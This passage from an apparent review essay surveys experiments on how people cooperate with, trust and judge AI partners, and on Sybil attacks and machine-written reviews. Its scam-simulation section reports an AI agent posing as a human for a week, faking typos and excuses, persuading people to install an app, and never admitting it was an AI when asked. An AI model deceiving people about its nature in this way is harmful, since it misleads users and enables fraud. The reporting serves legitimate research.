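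People contributed almost the same amount under both labels. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5. Mutzner and colleagues added this test after registering their study plan. Forty-four participants said they had doubted what they were told about their group, but excluding them did not change the conclusion. In the title of the first version, from January 2026, the researchers wrote that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation. In the August revision, they limit the finding to groups that see only pooled results.

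The bot's behaviour made no significant difference either. People gave about as much when it contributed all 100 tokens every round as when it contributed none. Since they hardly responded to its behaviour, it is unsurprising that they did not respond to its label.

Yet showing people only their group's total does not by itself remove the effect of a label. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play a similar game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Every player was a person, but some groups believed that their three partners were machines. Even when members saw only the total, people in these groups contributed 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less per round than people who believed everyone was human. In an extra comparison, people told that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed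 no less than those who believed everyone was human.

So having other people in a group seems to protect a machine, as Mutzner and colleagues also suggest, but it does not if people can single the machine out. In Harrell and Traeger's groups, which were half human, each member gave tokens to a particular neighbour, and known bots received less.

Makovi and colleagues then let members pay to reward or punish one another after seeing each contribution. Rewards alone and punishment alone each raised contributions, but the gap between supposed people and supposed machines remained. When members could use both, there was no longer a clear gap. This may be because of how people responded to rewards. When only rewards were available, people who believed their partners were machines contributed less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded.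 They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible, although members punished in at most about 4% of the cases where they could.

The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so the explanation is tentative. The gap closed because adding the second tool raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens but did not raise contributions to supposed humans.

### Who gets the machine's earnings

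von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, checked the instructions of 160 studies and found that 132 left out what happens to the money a machine earns. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people, most of whom chose 30 times between a split that favoured themselves and one that was better for their partner. The table gives the proportion who chose to share with their partner.

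| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants received no information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

When a person stood to gain, most of the difference in how participants treated people and machines disappeared. Participants who were not told whether a person would benefit behaved as if the machine kept the money, and von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form such beliefs in a self-serving way. Many earlier findings about machines may therefore partly reflect doubt about whether anyone would benefit.

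This could also explain why a few machines in a group do not reduce contributions. In Makovi and colleagues' game, the pot grew by a factor of 1.6, so each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member. For each token, a contributor with three human partners gave up 0.6 and gave other people 1.2 in total. With one machine in the group, other people still got 0.8, and with three machines they got nothing, unless somebody collected the machines' earnings. But this explanation predicts that one or two machines would reduce contributions by a smaller amount, and the researchers found no reduction. Perhaps one other person in the group is enough to keep people contributing.

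A human beneficiary removed only part of the penalty, leaving a gap of about six points in the table and seven in the prisoner's dilemma of Dvorak and colleagues. Participants at Jaume I University also exploited an agent they knew was acting for someone else. Outside the laboratory, a machine's earnings normally go to its owner. A label that names the owner might therefore recover much of the cooperation lost when a partner is labeled "bot", though none of these experiments tested one.

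### Judging people by how they treat machines

Labels also change what onlookers think of a person who refuses to help a machine. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this with 7,917 people. In the main game, a helper could share money equally with a partner who had none. A second player could pay to punish a helper who refused. A third player then decided how much money to entrust to the helper. That money tripled, and the helper chose how much to return.

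Helpers shared with 86% of people and 59% of bots. Those who refused a person were punished 48% of the time, compared with 27% for those who refused a bot. Refusing a bot also reduced trust less. The third player entrusted 68% of their money to helpers who had shared with a person and 14% to those who had refused, a difference of 54 points. When the partner was a bot, the figures were 63% and 27%, a difference of 36 points, so the reputational reward for sharing was about a third smaller.

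A difference of a third is enough to matter in the first section's example, where a donor who refuses a partner saves 1 point and later loses 1.5. If the later loss is a third smaller when the partner is a known machine, it equals the 1 point saved, and a selfish donor has no reason to help. If the machine is hidden, the donor loses the full 1.5 points. This is only an illustration, since trust in the experiment is not measured in the same units as help in the model.

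The researchers also tested whether telling people about the shared norm reduces the difference. In one study, they told the players who entrusted money that 93% of people thought helpers should share. This raised the trust that bots gained by sharing with people from 44 to 55 points, but did not clearly change the trust that people gained by sharing with bots. In the other study, a vaguer message about a majority raised the trust that people gained by sharing with bots from 37 to 46 points, but did not clearly change the trust that bots gained by sharing. Appealing to a norm may therefore work better than the advice that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave, but the evidence is mixed.

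Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested labels in a sample of 2,442 Reddit users. They gave some users' posts and comments symbolic awards worth a dollar, from an account that either looked human or introduced itself as a bot. With each award they included a short message praising the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explaining that the post had won a lottery. The other users received no award.

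People were more likely to send a thank-you message to the apparent human. The label otherwise had little effect, and none of the awards made people post more. After winning a bot's lottery, users wrote fewer and shorter contributions over the next 12 hours than users without an award. This difference could be due to chance, because the researchers compared many groups and outcomes and did not correct for the number of tests, although they had originally planned to.

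The label therefore affected how people treated the giver more than how they behaved towards everyone else. The apparent humans were the researchers' own accounts, so users were thanking a partly invented identity, and they had not consented to the experiment. Reddit quietly restricted two of these accounts during the study. Oda and colleagues argue that clear labels for machines are essential, because people react differently when they think they are dealing with another person.

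### Machines that talk

In a more recent experiment, conversation removed the drop in cooperation that comes from knowing a partner is a machine. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play seven prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. Without messages, people cooperated 49% of the time. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%.

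People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about eight points less than people who chatted with the AI, though the gap narrowed in later games. The comparison may favor the AI, because people had 120 seconds to chat with it and only 40 with a person, and the two groups were at different universities. Anwar and Georgalos also did not test pairs of people without chat, so the experiment does not measure whether the label lowered cooperation when people could not chat.

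When people could chat before every round, an estimated 40% always cooperated with the AI, compared with 15% with a person. With a person, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move. Rather than exploiting the AI, more people cooperated with it unconditionally, perhaps because GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first. However, most pairs cooperated nearly all the time, so it is hard to tell someone who always cooperates from someone who would have retaliated.

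Labelling a partner as an AI can still have a negative effect when people talk with it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people held text conversations designed to build closeness. AI partners created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

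## Choosing between human and machine partners

In most of the experiments with labels, people played with whoever the researchers assigned to them. In a market or on a website, people can often choose, and machines compete with people for partners. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied this competition in three experiments with 975 people in Britain and the United States. (This Jiang did not work on *When Trust Collides*.)

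### The partner selection game

Each group had five selectors and ten candidates, who kept these roles throughout. In each round, a selector received 10 points and met two candidates, shown only as A and B. The selector sent them a question, such as how many points they would return, and each wrote a reply. The selector then either kept the 10 points or gave them to one candidate. If given away, the points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate returned as many as they liked. A return of 10 let the selector break even, and a return of 15 split the points equally.

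Candidates decided how much to return before they knew the selector's choice, so the researchers could also see what the rejected candidate would have returned. Selectors estimated both candidates' returns and then saw the actual amounts. They never met the same pair twice and had no record of a candidate's earlier rounds, so they could learn which kinds of candidates tended to return money, but not which individuals did.

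In the mixed groups, five of the ten candidates were bots running the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The bots' instructions contained the rules and an invented personality but no strategy. With random pairing, a selector met one person and one bot in about 56% of rounds, two people in 22% and two bots in 22%.

### When nobody knew about the bots

In the first experiment, the researchers compared mixed groups with groups made up only of people, and told nobody that bots might be present. On average, the bots returned 19.1 points and human candidates returned 11.4. The bots' replies were easy to recognise in principle because they averaged 120 characters, against 48 for people, although the instructions limited them to one sentence.

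Selectors chose people in 45% of rounds, chose bots in 41%, and kept their points in the rest. They made the most profitable choice about 68% of the time in all-human groups, compared with 57.5% in mixed groups. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have made the best choice in 75.5% of rounds.

By a rough calculation from the averages, selectors still did better in groups with hidden bots, ending a round with about 14 points compared with about 12 in all-human groups. The gain came from the bots' generosity, and it would have been larger if the bots had not been hidden.

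Selectors did not know which candidates were bots, so dislike of bots cannot explain the missed opportunities. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, the conference paper on the first two experiments, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues found that selectors did not avoid bots for some other reason, such as their style, either. Selectors chose based on how much they expected to get back, and each extra point they expected from a candidate raised the odds of choosing that candidate by about 38%. But they expected nearly the same from both kinds, 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people.

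### One running average for two kinds of partner

Jiang and colleagues call the selectors' mistake misattribution, which means crediting people with what bots did and blaming bots for what people did. They describe it with a standard learning rule, in which a belief moves part of the way towards each new result:

new belief = old belief + α × (points returned − old belief).

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, which is 0.2 in the table. The table is an illustration, not data from the experiment. A selector starts by expecting 12 points from anyone, then alternately picks bots that return 19 and people who return 11. The last two columns show the beliefs of a selector who can tell bots from people.

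| Round | Partner and return | One belief about everyone | Separate belief about bots | Separate belief about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bot, 19 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| 2 | Person, 11 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 11.8 |
| 3 | Bot, 19 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 11.8 |
| 4 | Person, 11 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| 5 | Bot, 19 | 14.6 | 15.4 | 11.6 |
| 6 | Person, 11 | 13.9 | 15.4 | 11.5 |
| Long run | | about 15 | 19 | 11 |

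The single belief ends up about four points too high for people and four points too low for bots. More experience does not correct these errors, because the belief is already an accurate average for people and bots together.

The selectors' beliefs changed in the same way. In the first round they expected 11.8 points from human candidates, who returned 12.9. By the last round they expected 13.7, but the human candidates returned only 9.7. This error came more from falling returns than from rising expectations. In the all-human groups, people also returned less as the game went on, but selectors' beliefs stayed close to the actual returns.

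Jiang and colleagues then fitted two versions of the rule to the selectors' estimates. One had separate beliefs about people and bots, with four learning rates that measured how much each kind of result affected each belief. The other had a single belief. When identities were hidden, the version with separate beliefs predicted the estimates no better than the simpler one.

Human candidates benefited when selectors could not tell them from bots. Selectors chose each human in 44% of rounds, almost as often as in all-human groups (46%), although the competing bots offered nearly eight points more. The averages imply that a human candidate kept about 8.4 points per round and a hidden bot about 4.5, because the bot gave more away and was not chosen more often.

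### What labels changed

In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots. Half of the groups also saw an icon marking each candidate as a person or a bot. In the first two rounds, selectors who saw the icons chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%. In the last five of the ten rounds, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%.

In the first two rounds, selectors preferred people even though they expected at least as many points from labelled bots (13.7) as from people (12.1). With experience they learned how large the difference was, and by the final round they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from people. The gap between what selectors earned and the most they could have earned fell to 2.7 points per round, compared with 3.9 in groups without labels.

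Labels also helped selectors judge promises. Bots returned what they had promised, while people tended to return less, especially later on. Selectors learned to discount people's promises whether or not they saw labels, but only those who saw labels learned that the bots' promises were reliable.

Selectors were still somewhat reluctant to choose bots. If they had taken one whenever it was available, they would have chosen bots in 78% of rounds rather than 54%. When Jiang and colleagues write that the bots "out-compete" people, they are referring to how often selectors picked them, not to earnings. By the same rough calculation, a labelled bot earned about 5.8 points per round in the second half and a human candidate about 7. Human candidates responded to the competition by returning less to the selectors who still chose them, which protected their earnings. This may not work for long, because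 selectors chose people more often in groups where people returned more.

The bots overcame the label because they were better partners than people. When players labelled as AI behave just as people do, the label can keep lowering their earnings. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played ten rounds in groups of three, in which any two players could agree on how to split 12 points. Some of these people were labelled as AI to the other players. In mixed groups, they earned about 18% less per round, and the gap did not clearly change over time.

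The two games also differ in what players can find out. A selector who underrates a bot sees its return and can correct the mistake. In the bargaining game, players made lower opening offers to a supposed AI than to a supposed person (players labelled human offered 2.4 points on average, against 3.3). If the supposed AI settles for less, the other players get no sign that they were unfair. Godazgar and colleagues attribute about 71% of the gap to worse terms within agreements and 29% to exclusion from them.

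They also told half of the groups that the AI players were acting for a human. The payoff gap was £0.148 per round in those groups and £0.160 in the groups where the AI supposedly acted for itself. The estimated difference is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives little support to the idea that naming a human beneficiary would remove most of the gap.

People can learn from a label only if they can connect results with partners. Selectors saw each candidate's return, but participants in Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game saw only their group's total, so they could not have learned in ten rounds whether the AI was a better contributor than the others.

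### Withdrawal when the game went on longer

The third experiment repeated the second with 18 rounds. With labels, selectors again avoided bots at first and favoured them later. Without labels, selectors also chose people less often over time, and in the second half they chose bots 50% of the time and people 41%. But these selectors increasingly kept their points instead of investing in anyone, whereas those with labels switched from people to bots.

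This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that concealment can wear down trust, though the effect was small. By subtraction, selectors kept their points in only about 9% of rounds in the second half, fewer than the 14% in the first experiment, but the direction of the trend over time changed.

Some of these refusals may have been sensible. If both candidates are people, and people have begun to return less than 10 points, keeping the points is the better choice. But selectors whose estimates were less accurate kept their points more often, and so did selectors who had just misjudged a return, even after allowing for how much they expected from the next candidates. This looks more like discouragement than shrewdness. In the worked example, a selector who cannot tell the two kinds apart still gets back about 15 points on average, so each withdrawal forgoes about 5. Individual returns,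 however, vary between 11 and 19 points for no reason the selector can see.

In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, players who were merely unsure whether ChatGPT was deciding showed no such reaction. But they played five short games, which gave them far less opportunity to become discouraged than 18 rounds of the same game. If withdrawal comes from repeated surprises, it will not appear in brief experiments.

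### How much depends on generous bots

Every bot in these experiments was generous, and Jiang and colleagues argue that this is typical of language models. When they gave several other models the same instructions, all but one small model returned more points than people did, and every model wrote longer messages. However, much newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and the researchers expect companies to deploy agents with aims other than helpfulness.

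Developers can also change how far a model trusts people. *Social Priors* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on favourable descriptions of people who use AI and the other on unfavourable ones. Each version had $10 and could send some of it to a partner, who would receive three times the amount sent. Even after ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the version trained on unfavourable descriptions sent $3.70 to a user of AI assistants and $7.30 to a person described in general terms. The other version sent about $8.60 to both. The experiment measured how much a model entrusts to others, not how much it gives back, but it suggests that a model's generosity comes from its training and could disappear if the training texts were different.

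Hiding which candidates are machines protects stingy people when the machines are generous, but it would hurt trustworthy people if the machines were selfish. Suppose that hidden machines return nothing, while people return 12.3 points, as they did in the all-human groups. If selectors cannot tell candidates apart, the average return falls below 10 once machines make up more than about 19% of the candidates. (This calculation is not from the paper, and it assumes that selectors choose at random.) Above that share, a selector does better by keeping the points, so trustworthy people lose partners because of what machines did.

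The bots could not learn, because the researchers gave them no information about earlier rounds. A bot that adapted to its earnings would probably not have stayed generous when its identity was hidden, since selectors chose bots that gave 19 points no more often than people who gave 11. When bots were labeled, generosity attracted selectors, so an adaptive bot would have had some incentive to stay generous. No experiment here tested this.

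The lack of individual reputations matters most. If selectors had seen what each candidate had returned in earlier rounds, as members could see a traveller's history in van Apeldoorn and Schram's field experiment, they could have found the generous candidates without knowing which were bots. In this game the label substituted for that record, and it worked well because all the bots ran on one model and behaved alike. The variance of returns within a group was 11.3 for bots and 42.0 for people. A selector would learn much less from a label that covered agents from a hundred developers, some generous and some predatory.

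Jiang and colleagues point out that a label also leaves people with a collective problem. Selectors could judge human candidates only as a group, so a person who returned more improved the reputation of all five human candidates but paid for it alone. Each therefore had a reason to let the others return more. Individual records would have given the benefit to the person who returned more.

The three experiments partly replicate one another. The groups without labels in the second experiment again chose people and bots about equally often, and the third experiment reproduced the reversal under labels. But the same team ran all three, using one game and one model. The Cognitive Science Society published the first two in its 2025 conference proceedings. The third, which provided the evidence on withdrawal, appeared only in the longer paper of July 2025. The researchers' institute, the Max Planck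 Institute for Human Development, lists no journal version among the 2026 articles in its *Publications*.

### A hidden partner with a harmful purpose

Selectors in this game would have gained by trusting the hidden machines more. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), however, the hidden machine simulated romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court a stranger by text message for weeks and then steer the victim to a fake investment site. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, mostly trafficked people whom gangs had forced to write the messages. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. More senior staff then took over to extract money.

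All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a machine that ran the trust-building stage alone. They gave cost as the main obstacle, since forced labour was still cheaper.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a machine could carry out that stage by asking 22 people to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors, waited before answering and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The other was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. Both partners followed a seven-day plan modelled on real scams, but without romance.

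Participants trusted the agent more, especially on questions about emotional trust, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, the agent and the human partner each asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants, and the person persuaded 18%.

With 22 participants, that is a difference of six people. Another ten people had dropped out, for reasons the researchers describe as unrelated to the study. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle app, which may have differed in appeal. The human partners were university recruits rather than practised criminals, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a hidden machine can win trust over a week and use it, but it does not give a precise estimate of the machine's advantage. Gressel and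 colleagues published the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

The larger experiment by Kleinert and colleagues had a similar result. After conversations designed to build closeness, participants' closeness ratings rose by 1.33 points with an AI they took for a person and by 1.07 with a real person. After small talk, they rose by 0.99 with the AI and 1.13 with a real person. The AI therefore had the advantage in the kind of conversation that romance scams depend on. In Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human*, the researchers call for clear ethical and regulatory safeguards against misuse.

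The selectors' best clue in the selection game was long, attentive replies, which came from the partners who paid best. A selector who learned to favour such replies would have earned more. The same preference would be dangerous in the scam study, where the agent used attentiveness to draw people in. One participant described the agent as "a very good listener". Any machine can easily produce attentive replies, so they are informative only as long as the machines producing them happen to be honest.

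Learning from results eventually corrected the selectors' beliefs, but it also comes too late for a scam victim. Selectors saw the result of their choice after every round. Scam victims receive weeks of kindness, and are often allowed to withdraw a small profit, before a single large loss. The selectors' initial wariness of labelled bots cost them money, but it would be useful protection against such a scam.

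Suspicion did not protect the participants either. Some doubted the agent, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was a person after all. When it forgot one participant's name, it blamed its bad memory. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, which Gressel and colleagues attributed to hindsight.

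Asking directly did not help either. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's instructions, which told it not to reveal that it was an AI. They then asked each model five blunt questions, including "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. In 300 attempts, no model admitted to being an AI.

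## Rating systems, hidden bots and cheap identities

The selectors in those experiments had no record of individual candidates. Online platforms usually supply one in the form of stars and reviews from earlier users, but hidden machines can leave stars and reviews too. Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues (2026), in *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments*, tested how people behave when most of the ratings they see come from bots. ("Stigmergic" refers to coordination through traces in a shared environment, which is how termites build their nests.)

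### Honest bots and deceptive people

Groups of five searched a grid of 225 cells, each hiding a value from 0 to 99. In each of 20 rounds, every player opened three cells, added the values to their score and rated each cell with up to five stars. The larger a cell's share of all the stars so far, the darker it looked to the whole group. Ratings did not change the rater's score. But the researchers paid €20 to the highest scorer, €15 to the runner-up and €10 to each of the others, so players could gain by luring rivals to poor cells.

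Seventy of the 185 participants played in groups of five people. Each of the other 115 played with four bots but believed the bots were people in the same room. The bots followed strategies modelled on those of people in earlier games. Honest bots gave more stars to better cells, deceptive bots gave more stars to worse ones, and neutral bots gave every cell the same number. The researchers also designed "optimised" bots to maximise their group's score, and these gave stars only to cells worth more than 50.

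| The other four players | Participants | Participants' average score (1 = maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bots | 10 | 0.56 |
| Optimised bots | 20 | 0.48 |
| Neutral bots | 30 | 0.43 |
| People | 70 | 0.40 |
| Deceptive bots | 10 | 0.31 |

The remaining 45 participants played with a mixture of honest and deceptive bots, and they scored higher the more honest bots there were.

But people with more honest bots around them were also more likely to deceive. When four bots rate honestly, the grid already shows where the good cells are, so a player who gives misleading stars loses little and may hold the others back. Participants grouped with four deceptive bots more often rated honestly or neutrally. In those groups the dark cells are poor ones, so a player who wants to find a good cell again has a reason to mark it honestly.

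The honest bots shared what they knew with everyone, including players who misled them, much like the machines that always help in Pires and Santos's models. Nobody could see who had given which stars, so deceivers had no reputation to lose.

The optimised bots do not fit this pattern. Their ratings were informative too, yet more participants rated honestly alongside them than in any other condition. Bassanetti and colleagues suggest that people followed these bots' example, but then one would expect people to follow the honest bots as well. With 20 participants in one condition and 10 in the other, chance may explain some of the difference. The comparison with all-human groups is also imperfect, because the researchers ran those sessions eight months later, in another laboratory and with younger participants. Since no participant knew about the bots, the experiment measures the effect of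 honest and deceptive ratings, and four people who rated as the bots did would presumably have had the same influence.

### What it costs when names are free

Platforms such as eBay record how each member has behaved, but the record belongs to an account, which its owner can abandon for a new one. In the earlier calculation, this halved the largest share of never-helping machines at which cooperation could survive, because people gave strangers the benefit of the doubt. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what happens when people stop trusting strangers in this way.

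For months, a participant who said she was 15 deceived an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting, members agreed to give a coordinator evidence that they were real parents, and the suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, neither earns anything. After every round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers take their places, so players stay for ten rounds on average when α is 0.1. Everyone can look up the full history of any name.

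Cooperation is easy to sustain if names are permanent. Everyone can cooperate with newcomers and with players who followed this rule in the previous round, and defect against anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule by defecting gains 1 point but loses 2 in the next round, earning −1 instead of 1. If players can change their names at will, however, a defector can return as a newcomer every round and defect again against partners who cooperate.

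A community can stop this by making newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, or veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Online traders of *Magic* game cards had a similar custom, in which the trader without a reputation sent their card first and hoped the other would send theirs.

With α at 0.1, a veteran who cheats a cooperative partner gains 1 point. The cheater has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round, so to deter cheating, starting again under a new name must lose them at least 1/0.9, or 1.11, points. Suppose veterans defect against newcomers 58% of the time, using a random signal that everyone sees to decide when. A newcomer then expects to lose 0.05 points in the first round, while a veteran expects to earn 1.06, because veterans sometimes gain by defecting against newcomers. The difference is 1.11, just enough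 to cancel the gain from cheating.

When a veteran collects dues from a newcomer, the two earn 1 point between them instead of 2. In a large population where nobody makes mistakes, veterans have to collect dues with probability 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)), which lowers the average payoff per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α).

| Average stay | Chance that a veteran collects dues | Newcomer's first round | Average payoff per round |
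|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51% | −0.01 | 0.995 |
| 10 rounds | 58% | −0.05 | 0.947 |
| 5 rounds | 69% | −0.11 | 0.889 |

The community loses about half a point for each newcomer, however long they stay, so the loss is small in a stable community and large in one with high turnover. If people stay for fewer than about 2.6 rounds on average, the formula gives a probability above one, which means that one round of dues cannot deter anyone.

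Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody broke the rule would spare few innocent newcomers in a large community. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, a round without mistakes occurs about four times in 100,000, so newcomers would almost always face distrust. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues. Any arrangement must penalize starting again under a new identity, and dues do this with relatively little waste because half of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran.

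### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

An entry fee of 1.11 points would deter cheats just as well as dues do, without any defection. If the community shares the fees among its members, a player who stays ten rounds gets the fee back at about 0.11 points per round. But sharing gives people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and anyone who expects a short stay loses by joining.

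If the platform keeps the fees, differences in wealth become a problem. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money matters a hundred times more to the poor than to the rich. With α at 0.1, a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating would cost the poor the equivalent of about 111 points, while a whole stay in the game is worth only 10. The poor would stay away, but a lower fee would let the rich cheat and pay the fee again.

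Friedman and Resnick therefore prefer once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary issues each person one special name per community. People can still use ordinary names, but everyone defects against those, so a cooperative player has no reason to choose one. Others can trust a newcomer with a special name from the first round, because nobody can get a second special name. Everyone then cooperates except by mistake, and nobody has to pay to join.

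The intermediary does not need to know who uses which name. The paper compares the method to putting a letter with the new name in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks the applicant's signature on the outside and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. Personhood credentials, which the next section describes, use the same idea of one name per person.

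### Many names at once

An operator who uses many names at once can also make them vouch for one another. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) defines such an attack as one party posing as many in a computer network. For example, a backup service might store each file on five computers so that no single owner can destroy it, but this fails if one owner runs all five under different names. Similarly, references from five accounts provide no independent support for one another if one person wrote them all.

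Self-dealing can even earn an operator points. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, when one of the operator's accounts helps another, the operator loses 1 point and gains 2, and onlookers give the helper a good label. The models in earlier sections rule this out by pairing players at random, but on most platforms users choose whom they deal with.

Douceur proved that without a central authority to certify identities, one person can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One such assumption is that everybody has about the same resources. If that were true, a network could give every account a demanding task at the same moment, and someone with a hundred accounts would fail most of the tasks. In practice, some people have far more computing power than others, and nobody can test a large network all at once.

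*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes from this proof that only trusted certification could end the attacks completely. The survey adds that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive, and the certifier also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Why a score that treats everyone alike can be copied

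Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric measure of reputation can discount fake accounts well enough to replace certification. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains that a measure is symmetric if reputations stay the same when someone relabels the accounts. Such a measure depends only on who rated whom and how, and gives no account special standing. A member's total of positive ratings is symmetric, even if ratings from highly rated members count for more.

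An attacker can defeat a measure based only on the pattern of ratings by copying the whole pattern. Suppose Ana is the most trusted of 50 members and Ben is the least. Ben opens 50 accounts, names one of them Anna, and has them rate one another exactly as the real members did. The platform now holds two identical webs of ratings, so the measure must give Anna the same score as Ana. Ben has matched the most trusted member's score without a good rating from any real person. A more sophisticated formula does not help if it also uses only the pattern, because Anna's position is identical to Ana's.

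The solution is to measure trust from one user's point of view. Suppose Carla has had five good exchanges with Ana, and Ana has had one with Ben. Carla can treat these numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculate how much trust could flow from her to another account, which mathematicians call the maximum flow. Ben gets at most 1, because all the trust must pass through the pipe between Ana and him. His 50 accounts can praise one another thousands of times, but Carla's trust can reach them only through that same pipe, so none of them can score above 1 either. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which asymmetric measures like this one, based on paths or flows, resist fake accounts.

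This protection has gaps. Each of Ben's 50 accounts can have a score of 1 in Carla's eyes, so he could still cheat her by getting a small favour through each one. A platform that counts votes can close the first gap by letting only one point in total pass through the pipe, however many accounts are behind it. An honest newcomer has no pipe leading to them, so they start with nothing, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

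Carla's scores also apply only to her. A member she trusts may be a stranger to someone else, which brings back the disagreements that undermine cooperation when reputations are private. A platform can restore a single public score by measuring trust from a fixed set of accounts it has vetted, but then everyone's reputation depends on how well it chose those accounts.

### What machines change

Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, who studied online identity, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Machines remove much of that limit. To copy a community as Ben did, an attacker once had to write every message or hire people to do it. Now one operator can have software write the messages, answer replies and keep dozens of accounts active for months. The accounts on r/changemyview gathered their 10,000 points of karma from real users,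 which shows that such histories can be built without self-praise.

Dues are also less effective if they consist of time. Traupman mentions CAPTCHAs and computing tasks as ways to stop automated mass registration. Passing a test, waiting a month or making polite small talk takes a person effort, but a machine can do it on many accounts at once. Dues that newcomers pay in money or goods still cost the machine's operator as much as anyone else.

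Readers cannot be expected to recognise machine-written reviews any more than they can recognise machines in chat. In the experiments reported in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people told real product reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, about what guessing would give. Language models did no better and tended to believe that reviews were real. People were suspicious of praise and particularly bad at spotting fake negative reviews. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to automated fraud unless they verify that reviewers bought the product.

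Counts of machine-written reviews are less reliable, because they depend on the accuracy of detectors. Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* relies on a detector that the company sells. A review written by a chatbot may also express a real customer's opinion.

In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied machine-written reviews without using AI-text detectors. They took 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, and compared the weeks before and after ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released models. Some Trustpilot reviews are verified, meaning the site links them to a confirmed purchase or experience. Machine-written fakes should mostly be unverified, so the researchers tested whether unverified reviews changed more than verified reviews of the same companies.

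New models slightly lowered ratings in unverified reviews. Relative to verified reviews, the average fell by 0.017 stars, the share with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share with five stars fell by 0.46 points. Price cuts did not have this effect. New models also brought short bursts of reviews. Verified reviews hardly changed.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies use the models more to attack competitors than to praise themselves. That would exploit the blind spot for fake negative reviews that Meng and colleagues found. But Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, and its filters may catch self-praise more easily, so researchers may see mainly the attacks that remain. Unhappy customers may also have found it easier to write complaints with a better model. The method captures only the change around each date, so it cannot show how many reviews machines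 write overall. The models it covers are also now at least two years old.

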